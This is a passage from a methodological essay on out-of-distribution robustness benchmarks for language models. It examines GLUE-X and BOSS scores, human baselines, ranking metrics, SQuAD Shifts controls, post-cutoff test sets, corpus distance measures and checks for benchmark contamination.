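Typical scores differ between tasks even with the same encoder. The average over all pairs of candidates is 45.6 in sentiment analysis and 68.1 in toxicity detection, perhaps because most toxicity datasets contain hostile remarks about the same groups. Implicit Hate's score of 69.05 with Civil Comments is about average for toxicity detection but would be the fourth highest in sentiment analysis. A fixed limit such as 70 is therefore stricter in one task than in the other. Publishing the scores for every pair, as Yuan and colleagues did, lets readers see how unusual a given score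 is.

### What human scores add

Chance gives a lower reference point, and human performance can give an upper one. The annotators Yang and colleagues hired for GLUE-X had practised only on examples from the original dataset. Like a fine-tuned model, they knew how that dataset used its labels but not how the shifted set did. If such annotators often disagree with the published labels, the texts may be hard, the labels may be wrong or the labelling rule may have changed. A human score cannot separate these causes, but it shows how much of a model's error might come from the test itself.

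Human scores are not a substitute for the target drop. People have read reviews, news and exam questions all their lives, so their scores do not measure how much a model loses by training on a different kind of text from the test set.

People averaged 80.14 on GLUE-X's eight tasks, and the best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 74.62. Nearly half of this 5.5-point lead comes from the Grammar Test, CoLA's shifted test set, where people scored 59.0 and ELECTRA-large scored 37.9 in Matthews correlation. If the two labels were equally common and errors were split evenly between them, the 21-point gap would be half as large in accuracy, and the overall lead would shrink to about 4.2 points.

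The paper's table comparing people with GPT models repeats the human average of 80.14, but the eight human scores in that row average 81.3. The scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP differ from those in the main table and total about nine points more. The same table gives ELECTRA-large an average of 69.68, although its eight scores average 74.68. Yang and colleagues therefore describe GPT-3.5, which averages 66.90, as slightly worse than ELECTRA-large, when it was nearly 8 points behind.

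The reported comparison of GPT-3.5 with people mixes two units. The 7.82% decrease for people is relative to their original score, but the 11.49% decrease for GPT-3.5 is the difference in points between its original score of 78.39 and its shifted score of 66.90. GPT-3.5's relative loss is 14.7%, which is almost twice that of people, not one and a half times as the reported figures suggest.

The human loss appears to be overstated. Yang and colleagues' human score on the original data is 87.1, the same as Nangia and Bowman's average for all nine GLUE tasks. That average includes WNLI, which GLUE-X leaves out and on which people scored 95.9. Without WNLI, the average is 85.9, and people lost 5.8 points, or 6.7%.

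Comparing losses task by task is more informative than comparing averages. The table uses four tasks for which GLUE-X's human figures are consistent and the metric stays the same. The human scores on the original data come from Nangia and Bowman.

| Task | People, original data | People, shifted data | People's loss | ELECTRA-large's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
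| MNLI | 92.0 | 84.1 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| CoLA | 66.4 | 59.0 | 7.4 | 36.5 |

On QNLI, people lost almost as much as the model, so harder questions or doubtful labels may explain much of the model's loss. On CoLA, people lost 7 points and the model lost 36, a gap that a harder test alone is unlikely to explain. People scored only 66.4 on CoLA itself, which makes their low score on the Grammar Test less surprising.

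However, two groups of people produced these scores, so part of the human loss may reflect a difference in method. Nangia and Bowman gave each worker 20 practice examples, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 items per task. A majority of five is usually more accurate than one person. Expertise also matters. On CoLA, their crowdworkers scored about five points lower than linguistics PhD students did in an earlier study.

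Low human scores can also reflect poor instructions. Nangia and Bowman could not find a short description of QQP's labelling rule that matched its labels. Their annotators scored 80.4%, while BERT scored 89.3% when trained on 364,000 examples and 77.8% when trained on 1,000. On the question pairs where all five annotators agreed, human accuracy rose to 89.4%. A model that beats people on such a dataset may only have learned the dataset's labelling conventions.

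### Averages and rankings

Yang and colleagues summarise robustness partly by average decrease, the percentage of its original score that a model loses:

average decrease = 100 × (original score − shifted score) / original score

The decrease in score doesn't show how good the model was to begin with. A model that guesses on both datasets has a decrease of zero. In the published version of GLUE-X, T5-small had the fifth-smallest decrease of the 19 models despite its low scores on the shifted sets.

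GLUE-X also uses the Friedman rank, which is a model's average rank across tasks. Because only the order of the models counts, this makes different metrics easier to combine, but it hides the size of the differences. If model A beats model B by half a point on three tasks and loses by 20 points on a fourth, A has the better Friedman rank, 1.25 to 1.75, even though B's average score is 4.6 points higher. On GLUE-X's sentiment sets, where most models score within a few points of one another, a small improvement can move a model up several places. A model's rank can also change when researchers add or remove other models.

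These measures can rank the same model quite differently. In the preprint, GPT2-medium was 11th of 16 models by average shifted score, 8th by Friedman rank and 4th by average decrease.

A plain average also rests on the assumption that every dataset should have equal weight. In BOSS's sentiment task, Davinci3 averaged 73.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 72.5% on the three shifted sets when Yuan and colleagues prompted them with Amazon examples. If DynaSent counted for 60% and the other two sets for 20% each, GPT-3.5 Turbo would be slightly ahead. If each example had equal weight, SemEval would make up 79% of the total, and Davinci3's lead would more than double.

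Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, tested how weighting individual questions differently affects benchmark results. On four benchmarks, including ANLI, they tried random weights and weights based on groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. Suite makers could apply the same check to whole datasets by recalculating the average with many random weightings and reporting how often the leading model changes.

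### Designs that hold more fixed

Some of these problems disappear if the test sets differ in only one respect. The best example is SQuAD Shifts, which BOSS rejected as too easy. SQuAD Shifts changed only the source of the passages, and models' scores fell much more than people's on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Because the task, metric and labelling procedure stayed the same, these drops are much easier to compare than those on NewsQA and SearchQA.

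Miller and colleagues set out what such a comparison measures. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. If L is a model's loss, meaning its error rate or a similar measure, then:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first difference arises if researchers have tuned their models to the original test set by using it repeatedly. The second is the effect of the shift. The third is sampling error in the new test set, which was typically about ±0.6 points of F1 on the new Wikipedia questions. Those questions served as a control because they came from the same source as SQuAD's. Scores on them fell only slightly, whereas they should have fallen sharply there too if models had been overfitted to the old test set or the new procedure had differed in some important way.

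The control can also remove the remaining effect of collecting new questions. The table makes this correction for a standard BERT-large model and for people, with gains shown as negative losses.

| New text source | BERT's loss from SQuAD | BERT's loss from new Wikipedia | People's loss from SQuAD | People's loss from new Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.9 | n/a | 2.7 | n/a |
| *New York Times* | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
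| Reddit | 11.5 | 9.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 11.9 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Human scores fell nearly as much on new Wikipedia questions as on Reddit and Amazon questions, so the drops probably have little to do with the text source. People answered only about 1,000 questions per set, so differences of a point or two may be chance. After the adjustment, BERT's drops on Reddit and Amazon remain large, but its drop on the *New York Times* almost disappears.

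Miller and colleagues also tested whether differences in difficulty explained the models' drop in scores. They sorted questions by answer type, by how much the question's sentence structure differed from the answer sentence's, and by the kind of reasoning required. For example, 8.3% of a sample of SQuAD questions required world knowledge to match different wordings, compared with 20.3% for Reddit and 18.8% for Amazon. They calculated models' scores for each type of question, then predicted the score on a new set from its mix of types. None of the three classifications explained much of the drop. Suite makers could use the same method to check whether a shifted set is harder only because it has more of a known kind of difficult question.

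To achieve this control, Miller and colleagues had to collect more than 37,000 new questions, with at least three answers to each. They also matched the passages' lengths to SQuAD's, and the questions are all in SQuAD's style, so the test sets don't measure how well a model handles long articles or differently worded questions. Someone who uses a model on news articles may face both at once. NewsQA includes both changes, but its scores can't be used to separate their effects.

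An easier way to keep the collection procedure fixed is to split one dataset by its metadata, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with restaurant types and product categories. However, the shifts are then limited to the variation within that dataset.

### What to publish for each test set

A suite's makers can't make every set comparable, but they can publish what readers need to interpret its scores:

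- The scores of random guessing and of the best constant answer, along with the number of examples per label.
- A human score on both the original and shifted sets, with the instructions, the number of practice examples and the method of combining answers.
- An in-domain reference, the score of the same kind of model trained on the shifted set's own distribution.
- The distance from the training set under several measures, with the encoder and the part of the input used for each.
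- The average and range of the model's scores over several training runs.

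## Choosing shifted sets when the training data is unknown

BOSS's criteria only work with a known training set, such as the Amazon reviews that Yuan and colleagues used for sentiment analysis. But a large language model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo can label a review without fine-tuning, because its developers pretrained it on much of the public web. Most developers keep the pretraining data secret, so researchers can't measure a test set's semantic distance from it. They also can't rule out contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions or their answers.

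### What "out of distribution" means for a large language model

Older and newer models differ partly in how much they learn about the tasks before fine-tuning. BOSS's T5 models were also trained on a large sample of the web, but they learned little about the tasks from it. Without fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 33.63% on DynaSent and 34.27% on SemEval, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it scored about 51% on both, so it made sense to treat those reviews as its training distribution. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.46% on DynaSent with only an instruction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which texts it learned this from.

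Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell which of their test sets were out of distribution for models whose training data is unknown, and that contamination might have inflated the scores. The only shift they considered certain was a shift in time, which requires test data newer than the model's pretraining data.

Yang, GLUE-X's lead author, raised the same problem in a 2023 survey with colleagues. They write that secret pretraining data makes it hard to define out-of-distribution examples, and they describe two substitutes, which are synthetic text and data from after 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended. But new text can still be very similar in kind to the training data. For example, the GPT-3 texts in ToxiGen and WANLI resemble what a model trained on the web would produce.

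### BOSS's results for language models in 2023

Yuan and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA-7B and two OpenAI models, Davinci3 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table compares these models' zero-shot scores with the fine-tuned probe's scores.

| Shifted set | Probe | LLaMA-7B | Davinci3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 47.38 | 54.05 | 70.09 | 74.46 |
| SemEval | 49.90 | 37.60 | 66.86 | 68.33 |
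| SST | 75.16 | 46.43 | 77.13 | 77.04 |
| AdvCivil | 57.47 | 43.70 | 69.14 | 80.57 |
| Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 57.33 | 60.56 | 52.69 |
| ToxiGen | 68.83 | 59.98 | 69.04 | 72.76 |
| ANLI | 36.19 | 26.83 | 48.44 | 46.84 |
| ContractNLI | 37.06 | 68.18 | 37.40 | 50.82 |
| WANLI | 63.32 | 44.44 | 52.24 | 48.95 |
| CoNLL | 69.10 | 0.38 | 47.03 | 51.36 |
| E-NER | 48.01 | 0.07 | 35.52 | 30.29 |
| WNUT | 45.45 | 0 | 32.54 | 33.35 |
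| AdversarialQA | 51.19 | 30.22 | 55.50 | 50.49 |
| NewsQA | 63.77 | 40.78 | 54.78 | 47.68 |
| SearchQA | 37.47 | 45.80 | 63.74 | 64.38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the probe on eight of the 15 sets, including DynaSent and SearchQA, where it led by 27 points. In question answering, the probe did worst on SearchQA and best on NewsQA, while both OpenAI models did the opposite. The suite included these sets because a T5 model had failed on them, but that did not make them hard for a different model.

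These scores can't show how much of the improvement came from better generalisation. SearchQA's questions come from J! Archive, a public website of quiz-show questions and answers, and the OpenAI models may have memorised some of them.

The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on Amazon (85.63%) and DynaSent (74.46%) also can't be treated as a source drop, because Amazon is not known to be the model's training distribution. The Amazon score may not mean much anyway. T5-3B scored exactly 84.55% there both with and without examples in its prompt, although it scored close to chance on the balanced sentiment sets. If about 85% of the Amazon test reviews were positive, T5-3B would get these results by calling nearly every text positive, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score would be barely higher than that of a model that always answered "positive".

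### How later work uses the suites

Later studies have often assumed a shift without checking for one. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Mixtral on 300 product reviews from Flipkart, which GLUE-X also uses, and on 100 cases from DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset. The paper states that it assumes both datasets are out of distribution for these models. An earlier study had used the same datasets to test ChatGPT, whose training data ended in 2021, before DDXPlus came out in 2022. But Llama 2 and Mixtral date from 2023, so they may have seen DDXPlus in training.

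Other evaluators change the style of a familiar test. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that has assessed more than 50 models. Its out-of-distribution test uses 9,592 sentences from the DecodingTrust benchmark, which are SST-2 sentences rewritten with misspellings or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry or tweets. Deniz and colleagues consider these styles outside a model's training distribution, but Shakespeare and the Bible are common on the web.

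Some of the rewriting also changes the meaning. In one example, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" becomes "a soberly sad look on young women", which no longer sounds like praise but keeps its original label. The service's robustness score is the model's accuracy on the rewritten sentences, so a model that is bad at sentiment analysis gets a low score even if style doesn't affect its accuracy.

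BOSS still appears in the literature, mostly as a citation. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists it among robustness benchmarks, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites it as evidence that shifts cause sharp drops in performance. The term "out-of-distribution robustness" has meanwhile become looser, and *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it even to hallucination. There seems to be no published table of BOSS or GLUE-X scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 scores can't be used to judge current models.

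### Test sets newer than the model

Researchers can avoid some contamination by using data from after a model's cutoff, the date when its developer says its training data ends. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) did this in *BioStudyBench*, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of biomedical studies from public data. The latest cutoff among their eight models was June 2026, so they began with 404,019 records of papers that first appeared between July and September. Filtering left only 25 usable tasks.

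A finding can be new and still easy to predict. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null results. Leaving out null results makes the task easier, because a model that always predicts a significant effect only has to get the direction right.

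Li and colleagues ran every task with and without access to data and tools. The models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks from prior knowledge alone, and between 56% and 95% with access. Someone building a shifted test set could run a similar control by hiding part of the input. In natural language inference, for example, a model that often predicts the right label from the hypothesis alone may be relying on something other than inference.

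Dates need checking too. Li and colleagues excluded 95 candidates that had appeared earlier as preprints, and they warn that a published cutoff does not prove a model was trained on nothing later. Their tasks will no longer be new to models with cutoffs after September 2026, although they can repeat the procedure with newer papers. A suite built this way can't keep the same test sets for years, which makes it harder to compare old models with new ones.

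A test set can also be new without being distributionally shifted. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses 29 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, to test models whose training data is older. The models can't have memorized these exact problems, but the problems have the same format as those of earlier years and cover similar topics. The set is also small, so each problem is worth 3.4 percentage points.

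Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest a way to test whether a model depends on a familiar pattern. Before scoring, researchers choose changes that should not affect the skill being tested, such as new names, different numbers or irrelevant clauses. They then compare scores on the original and changed items. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model relied on the pattern.

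For a sentiment suite, researchers could collect reviews posted on the same website shortly before and after a model's training cutoff. The source and star-rating system would stay the same, so a lower score on the newer reviews would point to contamination or to changes in what people write about.

### Measuring distance from an open corpus

Distance from the pretraining data is measurable when that data is public. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, pretrained models from scratch on four known corpora and compared each corpus with ten benchmarks. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy (UCE), uses only word frequencies:

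UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

Q(w) and P(w) are the frequencies of word w in the benchmark and the corpus. H(Q) is the entropy of the benchmark's words, which is higher for a more varied vocabulary. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies are identical.

On each of eight benchmarks, UCE correctly ranked three corpora by the accuracy of the largest models trained on them. Kim and colleagues then filtered one corpus to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven commonsense tasks. Across five levels of filtering, accuracy on those tasks rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in UCE (correlation −0.997). Average accuracy on four other tasks showed no such trend.

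This link between distance and accuracy is far stronger than those in the fine-tuning experiments, but Kim and colleagues ranked corpora for a fixed benchmark. Suite makers have to rank benchmarks for a fixed corpus, so H(Q) varies. Suppose one benchmark uses four words equally often, another uses 16 words equally often, and each is compared with a corpus that matches it perfectly. UCE is 2 bits for the first and 4 bits for the second, although the distance is zero for both. Suite makers should therefore use the divergence alone, but they would still have to account for differences in difficulty.

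Comparing texts by meaning takes much more computing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) treats comparing every pretraining document with every benchmark example as intractable, and uses a small classifier to predict the similarities. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues embedded all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, but only 1% of its pretraining data. This took about two days on eight high-end processors.

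Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether similar texts help a model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on different data related to half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and tested it on the other half. As a control, they used TrueDetective, a set of mystery puzzles.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR | Accuracy on TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87.3 | 27.7 |
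| New versions of the first half's problems | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| Most similar other texts in Olmo 3's data | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |

Problems with the same logical structure raised scores by about 20 points, while texts that were merely close in embedding space made almost no difference. However, even the closest texts were not very close, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.4. Similar texts also did not substantially help on a set of Python exercises, and they lowered accuracy on a set of logic puzzles. Embedding distance from the pretraining data may therefore not capture the kind of similarity that affects scores most.

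Researchers can avoid most of this uncertainty by training small models on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typos. Adding typos to a chosen share of the words then creates a shift of known size. Such a model is useful for testing a distance measure, but the results may not apply to a model trained on text containing millions of real typos.

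### Checking for contamination

A contamination check asks whether a model could have reached an answer without the skill being tested. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways in which this can happen:

- Direct: the training data contains the test item, perhaps reworded or translated.
- Derivative: it contains the document on which the item is based.
- Temporal: it contains the later event that settled the answer.
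- Distributional: it contains many items with the same pattern.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. A private set of questions about CNN articles could still have derivative contamination, because the articles may be in a model's training data.

Developers can search their own training data, but outsiders usually can't. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a search of the post-training data for material from 30 benchmarks. The search matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of the total, from 22 of the benchmarks. The developers removed the 20,671 matching samples, but a search of post-training data can't find copies in the much larger pretraining data.

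Standard filters look mainly for shared strings of words and miss most rewritten material. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that teach the solution to a test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. When they ran several developers' filters on these duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. They also added duplicates of half of MuSR to the fine-tuning data, at a realistic rate of four per 10,000 examples for each problem. This raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points.

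Without the training data, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces CoDeC, which measures how a few examples from a dataset affect a model's confidence on the rest. The examples usually raise confidence if the dataset is new to the model, but can lower it if the model has memorised the dataset. For benchmarks with annual editions, the median contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions released after a model's cutoff. This supports the method, but a difference between medians doesn't show whether a model was trained on a particular test set.

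Boglioni and colleagues had less success when they used two methods to check whether OPT and OLMo2 had seen their inference test sets in training. Most results were inconclusive, though the team concluded that the models had probably not memorised the sets outright. OLMo2's training data is public, but it was too large to search directly with the tools they had.

Even a confirmed match between a test sample and the training data doesn't show how much the match raised the model's score. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on benchmark samples with exact matches in its training data. Those samples might also be easier, since common texts are more likely to appear on the web. Running the same comparison on a model trained without those samples would help separate the effect of the matches from the effect of easier samples.

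### Defining the shift by the fine-tuning data

Researchers can fine-tune the model on a dataset they choose and define the shift relative to that dataset. The test then shows whether what the model learns from one dataset carries over to another, even if it saw similar texts in pretraining. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach with detectors that use a language model's internal activity to recognise harmful prompts. After training on one dataset, the paper's own detector scored 4 to 8 F1 points lower on other datasets than in-distribution. One of those datasets, XSTest, includes harmless prompts that look harmful, so some of the drop may be due to its difficulty.

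Boglioni and colleagues used the same definition in their experiments, with MNLI or SNLI as the training set. The correlations between shifted sets showed no general pattern. They were no stronger in larger models and differed little between the two training sets. For each test set, at least one model did well, but every model did badly on at least one set.

Much of BOSS's procedure still works under this definition. Suite makers can choose a large, varied training set, match the labels and look for new text sources. They can also calculate the similarity score, as long as they present it as distance from the fine-tuning data and don't claim that the texts are new to the model.

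The difficulty measurements need repeating with current models. ANLI was BOSS's hardest inference set. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models on 128 MNLI examples and tested them on a two-label version of ANLI, where guessing gives 50%. Four sizes of OPT scored between 49% and 53%, while OLMo2 32B scored 68.3%. With so few training examples, results can vary widely between runs. The same OLMo2 model averaged 81.8% on SNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points over three runs.

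The target drop is more useful than the source drop here because contamination partly cancels out of it. If contamination in pretraining adds 10 points to a model's score on the shifted set, the source drop shrinks by 10 points. But the target drop stays the same if a model fine-tuned on the shifted set's own data also gains 10 points. The cancellation won't be exact if fine-tuning on the shifted data helps the model recall what it memorised.

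Examples in a prompt are a poor substitute for fine-tuning data in this definition because they change a model much less. In BOSS, Davinci3 did better on SemEval's tweets with examples from Amazon reviews in its prompt (68.88%) than with examples from SemEval (65.14%).

Suite makers should also test each model on the shifted set before fine-tuning. T5-3B's accuracy on SST rose from 37.68% to 74.13% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, so most of its skill came from the training set. A current model may start with a high score, and fine-tuning on reviews could then lower its accuracy on other texts. With only the score after fine-tuning, suite makers could not tell whether a model learned little from the training set or lost an ability it already had.
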